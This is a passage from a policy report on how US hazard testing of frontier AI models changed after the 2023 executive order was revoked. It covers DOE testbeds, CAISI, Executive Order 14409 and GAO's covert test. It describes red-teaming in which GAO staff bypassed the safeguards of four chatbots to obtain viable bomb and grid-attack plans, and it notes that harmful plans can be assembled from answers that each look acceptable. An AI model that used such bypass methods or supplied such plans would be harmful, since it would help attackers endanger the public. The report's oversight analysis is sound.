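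The comparison also holds only for the attack tested. If an attacker could change the readings by 3°C, B might do as badly as A. A forecast error also does not necessarily cut off anyone's power, because staff may notice it or other equipment may compensate. Sandia National Laboratories is working on this wider problem in a project named STAISYS, which puts AI into emulated energy systems and simulates attacks on them. Sandia's *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* says the team will run experiments at scale and estimate both the damage and the uncertainty in the results.

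### Did Mjölnir come from the 2023 order?

DOE presents the Mjölnir testbed as part of President Trump's AI policy, citing his AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the Genesis Mission, which he launched that November. It also mentions the mission's $293 million in competitive funding, but does not say that any of that money paid for the testbed.

The plan for a testbed is older than both policies. In June 2025, DOE's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2026 Congressional Justification* proposed "a dedicated AI testbed" to assess the security of AI in energy systems, under a new CESER programme called Artificial Intelligence for Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems (AI-FORTS). By March 2026, DOE's *CESER Strategic Plan 2026-2030* already mentioned expanding "the AI testbed", so an early version probably existed before the public launch in April.

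Some of the work under AI-FORTS dates from the Biden administration. Sandia Lab News (2026) reports that in 2024 CESER funded C2E2, a project to detect and locate attacks on the grid. DOE's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) now describes C2E2 as part of AI-FORTS. But C2E2 uses AI to protect the grid, so its 2024 funding is little evidence of when CESER decided to test other people's models.

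DOE's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows $33.7 million for risk-management tools at Livermore in fiscal 2025, $14.5 million in 2026 and a request for $18.1 million in 2027. It does not separate the Mjölnir testbed from the laboratory's other projects, and DOE has not published when work on the testbed began.

On this evidence, Mjölnir came more from CESER's existing job of protecting energy systems than from either president's AI policy. The 2023 order may have helped, since it led to an assessment that listed attacks on AI as a risk. But no public document connects the testbed with section 4.1(b), and the budget request that describes Mjölnir came five months after Trump revoked the order.

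CESER's funding for AI is falling. DOE's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $33.5 million for fiscal 2025, $25.5 million for 2026 and a request for $17.8 million for 2027. The department describes the 2027 level for AI-FORTS as "slightly" lower than in 2025. CESER's total for AI would drop by 47% over the same period, but AI-FORTS may account for only part of that total. The department still plans to invest in the testbed and to get more companies to use it.

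### Could a model help someone attack the grid?

Mjölnir tests the AI models that defenders use, but not those an attacker might use. DOE's AI-FORTS programme covers both. *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* divides the programme into protecting energy systems from AI-enabled attacks, using AI to defend them, and securing the AI inside them.

In July 2026, CESER and Livermore announced Stormbreaker, an extension of Mjölnir for large language models and AI agents, which can use software tools to carry out tasks. According to DOE's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), infrastructure operators can use it to find out how well an AI system would support defensive work or help an attacker.

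Stormbreaker has two main methods. With "configuration transfer", users change one or more parts of the set-up, such as the instructions, the tools or the target, and measure the effect. For example, they could give an agent a network-mapping program and see whether it gets further into a simulated substation. With "limit discovery", they make a task progressively harder until the model fails. If an agent can break into a system with one layer of protection, they add a second and then a third.

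This is much closer to what section 4.1(b) required. Limit discovery also suits the order's requirement that tests cover near-term extrapolations of AI's capabilities, since testers can keep adding difficulty as models improve. But DOE has published no results from Stormbreaker, so it is unclear whether any current model can do serious damage in the simulated systems. The department offers the testbed to utilities, grid operators, energy technology providers and laboratories, and does not mention testing a frontier model before its release. Under the 2024 agreement, Commerce leads unclassified cyber testing, while classified cyber tests are outside CESER's public programme. DOE has not explained how it would report a worrying result from Stormbreaker to the model's developer.

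General hacking tests don't fully cover substations, which have specialised equipment and their own communication protocols. *CritBench* (2026) tests language models in digital substation environments that follow IEC 61850, an international standard. It evaluates whether an agent can explore the network, interpret the protocol and change the system's state. Changing the system's state matters most for safety, because reading a substation's messages does not by itself let an attacker cut off the power.

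In November 2026, DOE officials said the department was also using AI to help find vulnerabilities in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). Such models could show, for instance, which water pumps would stop if a particular substation failed.

DOE says C2E2 identifies the source of cyber threats with 95% accuracy and cuts the time needed to prepare grid data from two months to a few hours. Sandia's next task is to study hallucinations, in which a model invents information, because a hallucination could make C2E2 miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening.

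A model that finds a weakness for DOE might also find it for an attacker, though an attacker would usually lack the utilities' data and the laboratories' grid simulations. Stormbreaker's users could estimate how much that matters by removing these resources from an agent one at a time and seeing when it stops finding the weakness.

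## What did the January 2025 revocation end, and what did it leave in place?

Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended DOE's duty under section 4.1(b) to build hazard tests, but it did not by itself stop a test, cancel a contract or close an office. DOE's more detailed instructions on nuclear, chemical and biological testing were in NSM-25, Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, which remained in force until June 2026.

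### The two orders of January 2025

Trump revoked dozens of earlier presidential actions with Executive Order 14148. The legal notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* place the 2023 order at section 2(ggg), the 59th item by its lettering.

Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which dealt with what agencies had already done under the 2023 order. Section 5 set out a process:

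1. Three White House officials, responsible for science and technology, AI and crypto, and national security, had to review all the actions agencies had taken under the 2023 order.
2. Together with agency heads, they had to identify any action that conflicted, or might conflict, with the new policy.
3. The agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed.
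4. If that took time, officials had to grant any exemptions available in the meantime.

The new policy was to sustain and enhance "America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. DOE could have made a good case that its hazard tests were consistent with this policy, because they served national security and developers could refuse them. Section 4.2 of the 2023 order, which required companies to report on their largest models, was harder to reconcile with it.

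Executive Order 14179 asks officials to identify actions taken under the 2023 order that conflict with the new policy, and it allows agencies to revise those actions instead of ending them. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes Executive Order 14179 more broadly than its text does, as telling officials to terminate all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI.

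The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda on AI in government, and it released the new versions in April 2025. Joshua Geltzer, a White House lawyer under Biden, said on Just Security's *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape* that there was "a lot of continuity" in them. For example, they still called for testing AI systems before agencies use them. The memoranda did not cover DOE's hazard tests, but they show that a review under the new order could leave much of a Biden policy in place.

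Executive Order 14179 did not require agencies to publish the results of the review, and DOE does not appear to have released a list of actions it suspended, revised or rescinded. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers approved DOE's testing work, changed it or never looked at it.

### Why DOE could carry on

After the revocation, DOE kept the powers Congress had given it. Executive Order 14179 says that it does not impair the authority the law grants to a department.

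The department's 2024 memorandum with Commerce did not depend on the 2023 order, which it mentions only as background. DOE based its authority to sign on section 646 of its founding statute, which lets the secretary make contracts and cooperative agreements. Commerce cited NIST's statutes. Laboratory staff were to take part at the direction of DOE or NNSA, under the laboratories' existing operating contracts.

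The revocation made the department's AI model testing optional. For example, if a laboratory team was halfway through testing whether an open model could help someone attack a substation, it still had the same employer, computer and questions on 21 January, and the test was still lawful. But the secretary of energy could now cancel all such tests to save money without going against a presidential instruction.

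### What happened to each part of the work

| Part of the work | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Duty under section 4.1(b) | Ended in January 2025 | Executive Order 14148 |
| DOE's testing plan | Unknown | DOE never published it |
| Memorandum with Commerce | Probably still in force | Neither department has announced an end to it |
| NSM-25 | Ended in June 2026 | Trump rescinded and replaced it |
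| TRAINS | Continued until at least May 2026 | It grew to more than 10 agencies |
| Testbeds | Continued | DOE still describes and offers them |
| Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies | Renamed in November 2025 | DOE's new organisation chart |
| AISI | Renamed in June 2025 and again in 2026 | Commerce kept most of its tasks |
| NNSA's tests of Claude | Continued until at least August 2025, then unknown | Anthropic's account of its nuclear classifier |

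The plan is hard to classify because section 4.1(b) required DOE to implement it as well as write it. The deadline for writing it had passed almost six months before the revocation, so Trump cancelled the remaining, open-ended duty to carry it out. DOE may have formally withdrawn the plan, kept using it or simply stopped using it.

The memorandum with Commerce was to run until August 2029 unless either department withdrew on 30 days' notice. Commerce has continued to list coordination with DOE among its testing centre's tasks, which suggests that the memorandum is still in force, though one department may have withdrawn without announcing it. The trade news site ExecutiveGov also described the agreement in the present tense in 2026, but this is weaker evidence because the site was still using the centre's old name, the AI Safety Institute.

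It is less clear whether anyone still uses the agreement. The two officials it named as coordinators held posts whose titles no longer exist, although either department can appoint a replacement by written notice. The departments had intended to maintain a website on their joint work. In August 2026, NIST announced a new memorandum with DOE's Office of Science to support the Genesis Mission. The announcement covers biotechnology, quantum science, materials, manufacturing and the defence of infrastructure from cyberattacks. It does not mention the 2024 agreement or testing models for hazards. The new memorandum is compatible with the 2024 agreement and does not imply that it has ended, but it shows that the departments' attention had moved to these other subjects.

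### NSM-25 lasted 16 months longer

Geltzer presumed that the review under Executive Order 14179 covered NSM-25, because the 2023 order had called for the memorandum. His interviewer, Brianna Rosen, said in April 2025 that NSM-25 was still in place. Its five deadlines for DOE's testing work, which fell between February and July 2025, therefore all passed while it was formally in force.

Neither DOE nor the White House appears to have said whether the department met them. Some of this silence is reasonable, because the assessment of nuclear and radiological risks was for the president and would have contained secrets. But DOE could have announced that it had set up the pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests without describing the tests.

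Trump replaced NSM-25 with NSPM-11 in early June 2026, about six weeks before the second annual assessment was due. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and for making the military dependent on single suppliers. Neither problem has much to do with testing chatbots for weapons knowledge. DOE's nuclear testing duty seems to have ended because Trump replaced the whole document, not because officials had publicly objected to the testing.

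The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapons. The White House gave DOE other work:

- helping to write a plan for secure computing, including an AI "test range" for national security uses;
- forming partnerships with companies to protect their most advanced AI, which may include joint red-teaming;
- sharing data and models with the military and intelligence agencies; and
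- developing national security uses of AI through the Genesis Mission.

These tasks mostly concern AI that the government will use, or protecting American models from theft and from distillation attacks, in which a rival trains a model on another model's outputs. A joint red-teaming exercise could also test for nuclear hazards, but NSPM-11 does not require that.

The memorandum requires agencies to end certain contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but it lets agencies grant waivers of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". NNSA could probably use a waiver to keep testing such a company's model.

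NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex within 90 days, or by early September 2026. The annex would be a natural place for a duty to test models for nuclear risks, so it is uncertain whether DOE still has such a duty, even though the only public version is no longer in force.

TRAINS, the testing taskforce, also outlasted the 2023 order. NIST says it "continued to expand" under CAISI but gives only the number of agencies, so it is unclear whether all ten DOE laboratories still take part. AISI originally presented the taskforce as a way of carrying out NSM-25, which Trump later rescinded. NIST last updated its account a month before the rescission, so the account doesn't show whether TRAINS was affected.

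### The testbeds and DOE's public pages

Neither of the January orders gave the Department of Energy (DOE) a reason to shut down its testbeds, most of which serve ordinary science. DOE also left its testbed inventory online. A copy from October 2025 still described red-teaming of AI models, but it also said DOE would work with the AI Safety Institute, a name the Commerce Department had dropped four months earlier. The page may have stayed online simply because nobody updated it.

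The department's main AI page, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is better evidence. It dates from the last weeks of the Biden administration, but DOE last changed it in May 2026, and it now opens with Trump's Genesis Mission. It still describes the department as "leading the way by developing adversarial testing" of AI models, in a passage that lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and cyberattacks on the power grid. DOE evidently still wanted credit for this work 16 months after the revocation, although a web page is weak evidence of how much of it was going on.

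### The coordinating office and its staff

Trump's promise to revoke the 2023 order was awkward for the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, because DOE had opened it to comply with that order. In Latitude Media's *Urgency and purpose*, an interview from the weeks after the 2024 election, Fu pointed out that DOE had created an AI office during Trump's first term. She said her own office expanded that effort to other technologies.

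The office lasted about ten months after the revocation. Mintz's *DOE Organization Update* (2025), a chart from the end of May, still shows it with Fu in charge. On 20 November 2025, DOE announced a department-wide reorganisation. *DOE Creates New Fusion Office as Part of Major Reorganization* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that the office became the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) also describes this as a change of name.

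FedScoop's *Energy restructure includes fusion, AI and quantum offices* suggested that some of the old office's functions might have gone to a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, but DOE did not answer FedScoop's questions. According to Holland & Knight, the new office's job is to lead the department's development of supercomputers and AI. Neither office seems to have been publicly assigned to coordinate hazard testing, which Fu's office had listed among its responsibilities.

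The weakening of the coordinating office probably mattered less for nuclear testing than for biology and chemistry testing, because NNSA ran the nuclear work itself. The American Nuclear Society's *The DOE reorganization's impact on nuclear* found that the reorganisation had not cut any of NNSA's offices. Biology and chemistry had no comparable office in the department, so they depended more on the coordinating office.

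DOE also lost many staff in 2025, which Wu and Smith (2026) call a "major loss". There appear to be no public figures on how many of them had worked on AI testing. The department's staff numbers would be a poor guide anyway, because contractors employ most of the scientists at the laboratories. A budget cut is equally hard to find, because Section 4.1(b) had come with no separate funding for Congress or the White House to remove.

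### From AISI to CAISI

Commerce changed its testing centre more visibly. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft press release gave the renamed institute largely the same responsibilities. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which dropped the word "safety". He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

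The tasks changed less than the language. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would still be the industry's main point of contact, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests for national security risks. It would also work with DOE on evaluation methods and evaluations. NSM-25 had given AISI a similar role.

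The main differences were in what the centre would test for. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". In NSM-25, the White House (2024) had also asked AISI to test whether models could act maliciously on their own, and to address risks such as discrimination where appropriate. The agreement with DOE had added loss of control. Lutnick named none of these, although "such as" left room for them. He added foreign AI systems, which CAISI would check for hidden backdoors and other signs of malign influence.

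MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a turn away from reducing long-term risks and towards innovation, speed and competition with other countries. MacKenzie's interpretation is more accurate for the hazards that DOE and Commerce shared, since biological, chemical and cyber testing all stayed on the list. Carvao's better fits the omissions. The word "demonstrable" also marks a change from section 4.1(b), under which DOE was to prepare for capabilities that models did not yet have.

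The second renaming, in 2026, changed even less. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, replacing "AI" with "SI", and still includes coordination with DOE.

### How much did the revocation change?

The evidence that the revocation changed little is that related work continued after it. NNSA had begun testing models before Biden signed the order, and it started helping Anthropic with the nuclear classifier about three months after Trump revoked the order. TRAINS added members. Livermore's testbed for energy companies opened in 2026, and no one has documented that section 4.1(b) contributed to it. Los Alamos published its biology trial in December 2025, but this is weaker evidence because the laboratory had planned the trial in 2024 and may only have been finishing existing work.

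The revocation had little effect on DOE's deadlines. The order's only deadline for the plan had already passed, and the deadlines still to come were in NSM-25, which Trump left alone until June 2026. When he did act on NSM-25, it mattered more for DOE's formal obligations on weapons testing than the revocation had. There is a better case that the revocation mattered because it removed a public account of the work and a broad list of hazards.

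The claim about a public account is partly right. Section 4.1(b) did not require one, but while the order was in force, the White House issued statements on its progress, including the October 2024 statement that mentioned nuclear tests. These statements included little detail, but they gave Congress and reporters something to ask about.

The loss of breadth is the most serious of the three. Section 4.1(b) had made one department, DOE, responsible for tests covering six hazards, regardless of its own interests. Since January 2025, DOE has worked on the hazards that suit its existing programmes, mainly nuclear weapons and the power grid. It was doing little public work on chemistry even before the revocation, but Trump removed its obligation to do more. DOE's current list of threats does not name nonproliferation separately, and the department does not appear to have published any test of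 whether a model could help a government hide nuclear material from inspectors.

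## Who tests frontier models for the US government now, and what is left to the Energy Department?

By December 2026, other agencies led most of the testing that section 4.1(b) had assigned to DOE. The Commerce Department's centre leads unclassified tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are so good at hacking that the government should see them early. DOE contributes experts through the TRAINS taskforce, apparently still leads on nuclear risks, and runs testbeds for the energy industry. Its largest AI task is now building models for scientists.

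### What the AI Action Plan asked for

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, set out much of this division. Its recommendations to agencies mostly have no deadlines. It recommended that CAISI, as the Commerce centre was then called, lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, working with the developers and with agencies that had expertise in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. DOE has expertise in several of these, but the plan made it a partner rather than the leader. NIST cites the plan as the source of CAISI's task of collaborating with leading American developers.

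The plan did recommend that DOE and the National Science Foundation invest in testbeds, where researchers could try out new AI systems in secure, realistic settings and turn them into products, in fields such as agriculture, transport and health care. Such a testbed might show whether a crop-monitoring system works on a real farm, but it would reveal little about whether a chatbot can help someone make a chemical weapon. The White House also wanted DOE to support research on how to measure AI models. That research could improve hazard tests, but the plan did not commit the department to running any.

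### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission with Executive Order 14363 and made DOE responsible for its main product, the American Science and Security Platform. Under the Trump administration's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the platform is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with scientific data, AI agents, models for particular sciences, and tools for automated experiments.

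The secretary of energy had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges for the platform, and 240 days to review the robotic laboratories that could run experiments under AI direction. Within 270 days, by 21 August 2026, DOE had to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version on at least one challenge. These duties depend on available appropriations, as those in section 4.1(b) did.

The order does not require DOE to test models for hazards. Section 6, "Evaluation and Reporting", deals with evaluating the mission's progress. It requires the secretary to report to the president each year on the platform's capabilities, its users, the research results and the partnerships with companies. The security provisions are meant to protect the platform through classification rules, cybersecurity standards, export controls and checks on users. These measures might keep a dangerous model away from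 the wrong people, but DOE would not learn from them that the model was dangerous.

The omission matters because DOE may now build the kind of model that section 4.1(b) would have had it test. Biotechnology is one of the mission's priority fields, and the platform is meant to connect specialised models to automated laboratories. Hanke and colleagues had advised DOE in 2024 to test that combination in particular. The secretary could require such tests, since the platform has to meet security requirements "consistent with its national security and competitiveness mission", but could also satisfy the order without them.

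NIST joined the mission in August 2026. It is running two of its efforts through its AI centres for manufacturing and critical infrastructure, so at least this part of its newest work with DOE is separate from CAISI's model testing.

### Early access to models

In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the three new partners agreed to provide versions with limited or no guardrails, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The agreements also cover joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. The administration did not disclose the agreements' details or say what it would do about a bad result.

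The timing suggests hacking was the main concern. About a month earlier, Anthropic had announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could exploit vulnerabilities in widely used software without human help. The White House was also considering an order that would require developers to get government approval before deploying a model.

CAISI kept its existing list of cyber, biological and chemical risks. The list omits nuclear weapons, which is consistent with the 2024 agreement between Commerce and DOE. But a company that gives CAISI a model has not necessarily given it to NNSA, and no one has announced that the new agreements cover testing models for nuclear risks.

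The agreements reportedly allow testing in classified settings too. This could give DOE a larger role, since it had offered Commerce the use of its classified testbeds. But NSA and the Pentagon also have secure computers, so the work need not go to a national laboratory.

TRAINS links CAISI with the other agencies. It was already about 18 months old when *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* described it as a new taskforce, and NIST already counted more than 10 member agencies. The larger change in May was in the supply of models, because even a taskforce with many experts can do little before a release if most developers have not agreed to share anything.

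TRAINS has not disclosed its tests, but CAISI published a comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with other language models. CAISI used nine public benchmarks in cybersecurity, coding, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning, and an internal test of translating software from one programming language to another. Apart from the cybersecurity part, these tests measure a model's general capability and would not show whether it could help with a weapon.

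### A small centre with a new name

The centre that now does this work receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). DOE's CESER had about two and a half times as much for AI in fiscal 2026, although that money also pays for tools to defend the grid.

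Its leadership has also been unstable. One director lasted days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since been acting director.

The centre's current name, CAISSI, almost certainly comes from an order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", and the administration now uses "Super Intelligence". The centre was using its new name by 28 October, when FedScoop reported on the DualChem chemistry benchmark, and still used it in late November.

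A change in whom the centre answers to may matter more than its name. Two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions, so it is unclear how the arrangement works.

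CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on how models perform, which prompted questions from Congress in August. It still publishes some methods, and NIST is inviting comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring uplift. The guidance could improve other organisations' studies, but outsiders would learn more about current risks from the centre's own results.

### Executive Order 14409

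Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is mostly about defending computer systems, but section 3 creates a process for reviewing AI models:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on passes the threshold. NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether to designate it a "covered frontier model".
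3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners, who use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the trusted partners get the model. Officials may therefore have more than 30 days before a general release, if the developer lets them keep testing. NSM-25 had given NNSA a similar 30-day period for its initial nuclear evaluations.

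The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, noticed similarities between some of the order's tasks and those in the 2023 order. In the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it also described an apparent shift from AI safety to security. The two testing provisions differ in several ways:

| Feature | Section 4.1(b), 2023 | Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, 2026 |
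|---|---|---|
| Hazards | At least six, including nuclear and biological | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Responsible officials | Secretary of energy | Leaders of the Treasury, the Pentagon (through NSA) and Homeland Security |
| Early access to models | Not mentioned | Voluntary, for up to 30 days |
| Threshold | None | Classified |
| Effect of passing it | None | The model becomes a covered frontier model |

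The 2026 order is better designed in one respect, because it requires someone to decide which results matter. But it is much narrower. A model that was exceptional at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking would not meet the order's threshold, however dangerous it was. Its developer might still give it to CAISI under a separate agreement, but the special review would not apply.

The order does not name DOE, though the responsible officials must coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate", which could include it. The omission is still surprising because DOE is the lead agency for energy, and the order mentions local utilities among the infrastructure operators that should get help with cybersecurity. Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, has that task instead. NSPM-11, which Trump signed three days later, did give DOE a part in protecting companies' AI.

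Participation is voluntary. Section 3(c) bars using the order to require a licence or approval for new models, so the order leaves out the approval requirement that the White House had considered in May. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if large developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. It also noted that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers might therefore cooperate partly to avoid harsher government action.

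### The unpublished framework

Officials had until 1 August to develop the benchmark and design the voluntary framework, which sets rules for how developers and the government work together. A White House official told Axios that they met the deadline. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. White House staff went over the finished version with companies on 4 August, and Fortune (2026) reported that those present agreed to it.

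The White House decided not to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who said only participating companies would receive the details. According to The Next Web, the framework is not classified, but the benchmarks and thresholds are. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and the White House does not appear to have released it since.

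The reasons for keeping nuclear and biological test questions secret also apply to the cyber benchmark, but much less to the framework. The order says the framework should cover matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and the selection of trusted partners, and the government could explain its rules on these without revealing any test questions. Without that explanation, smaller AI companies cannot tell whether the government would want to review their models or how to become a trusted partner.

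Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites people who attended briefings as saying that one part of the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. That part doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art", and it excludes open models. The government can still test an open model once it is public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026. The assessment appears on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. But nobody can recall an open model after its release, so testing before release is more useful for open models than for closed ones.

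On 29 September, the White House presented another voluntary arrangement, an accord with the AI industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but by early November his administration had not said how it would check that they were complying. In October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). It is unclear whether the force will have any role in testing models.

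### A proposal for independent assessors

NSA's director helps set the cyber threshold and decides which models pass it. Mingyan Liu of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, argues that this concentrates too much authority in one office and leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch mistakes. In the federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), she proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners in consultation with NSA and CISA.

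Liu argues that these centres, whose agreements restrict outside work, would have no financial interest in whether a particular model passes. They also have secure buildings and technical staff, so she thinks the added cost and time would be manageable. An extra assessor would still take some of the 30 days, unless it checked the benchmark in advance and left NSA to test each model.

Most of DOE's laboratories are centres of the same kind, but none is among Liu's examples. She names MITRE's national security centre, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Her choice makes sense for a cyber benchmark, because all four already work with the agencies responsible for it. But they depend on the Pentagon for much of their work, and NSA is part of the Pentagon, so they would be less independent of the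 agency whose decisions they were checking than of the developers. DOE's laboratories would be further removed from NSA, and several have staff who study attacks on AI systems.

### The GAO's test of four chatbots

The most detailed public evidence from a government hazard test in 2026 comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released on 18 November, describes how GAO staff tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring without telling the companies.

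GAO chose the four chatbots because they were the most widely used. After talking to experts, it settled on two scenarios: building a bomb to cause mass casualties, and attacking the electrical grid to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each. Its staff asked for information and used common techniques to get around any safeguards they met. GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were feasible. It did not publish the prompts or reveal which chatbot was which.

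| Result | Platform A | Platform B | Platform C | Platform D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Bomb in a vehicle | Bomb in a vehicle | Drone attack on the grid | Firearms attack on the grid |
| Target | A specific hotel | A specific convention centre | Specific substations | Specific substations |
| Timing | Exact date and time | Exact date and time | None | Season |
| Safeguards triggered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
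| Safeguards bypassed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each plan took less than 12 hours. According to GAO's Kevin Walsh, experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and the grid attacks would have an effect. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Walsh concluded the companies do not fully control their products.

Four successes out of four prove that someone can get a workable plan out of these chatbots, but they do not reliably show how often an attempt would succeed. If the true success rate were 47%, four successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05). The results also cannot be used to rank the companies, because each chatbot had one test and the scenarios differed. Anthropic objected to the comparison between models. All four companies said their products had improved since the spring.

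How much the chatbots would help an attacker is also uncertain. GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, but said the chatbots put it together within hours, when the work might otherwise have taken weeks or months. That would save a lot of time, but GAO's summary of its method does not mention a comparison group that had only a search engine. The bombs and firearms in these scenarios are much easier to obtain than a virus or nuclear material, so a good plan may help this kind of attacker more.

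Representatives of one company told GAO that, of the more than 300 prompts GAO had sent, about a third had received harmless answers, a third refusals, and a third redirections towards something less harmful. Walsh replied that GAO had still got what it wanted. An attacker may be able to assemble a dangerous plan from answers that look acceptable one at a time. A benchmark that scores each answer separately, or a filter that checks only one message, could miss this.

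It is unclear whether DOE experts took part. GAO does not identify its experts in its summary, Walsh did not say where they worked, and neither GAO nor DOE has announced that the department was involved. The national laboratories were an obvious place to ask about explosives and substations, but GAO could also have found qualified people elsewhere.

Even if DOE had no part in the test, the grid half is close to what section 4.1(b) told it to do. A plan that names particular substations is plainly an output that "may represent" a threat to energy security. GAO did not need early access, a classified computer or a company's consent to get one. DOE could have run a similar test at any time since 2023, and may have done so in secret.

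### The six hazards in 2023 and now

The table shows who now appears to lead the testing for each of the six hazards that the 2023 order gave to DOE.

| Hazard in section 4.1(b) | Main tester in late 2026 | Latest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | NNSA, if the 2024 agreement still holds | NNSA's tests of Claude, which continued until at least August 2025 |
| Nonproliferation | Nobody has claimed the role | None |
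| Biological | CAISSI, for unclassified tests | Los Alamos's trial with ten volunteers, published in December 2025 |
| Chemical | CAISSI, for unclassified tests | DualChem, from October 2026 |
| Critical infrastructure | NSA and CAISSI, for cyberattacks | GAO's test of physical attacks on the grid |
| Energy security | DOE's CESER, for AI in energy systems and cyberattacks on them | The Mjölnir testbed and its extension Stormbreaker, both without published scores |

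DOE has kept the most important role in two areas, one because it holds nuclear secrets and the other because it has close ties with the energy industry. No other civilian agency can easily replace either advantage. But no public presidential instruction now requires DOE to use them to test models, and Trump's order against Anthropic interrupted at least some of NNSA's work in 2026.

None of the tests in the critical infrastructure row is publicly described as checking whether a model can help someone choose a substation and damage it with a drone or a rifle. GAO found that two chatbots could give this help. NSA's benchmark and CAISI's cyber tests measure whether a model can help someone break into a computer, and DOE's Stormbreaker does similar testing for energy systems.

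Classified testing for biological and chemical hazards has no publicly named leader either. The new classified benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, and neither DOE nor Homeland Security has announced the pilot project that NSM-25 called for. If the government does run such tests, a DOE laboratory is still a likely place for them, because it has the cleared staff and secure computers.

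## Did Congress ever fund or require the work?

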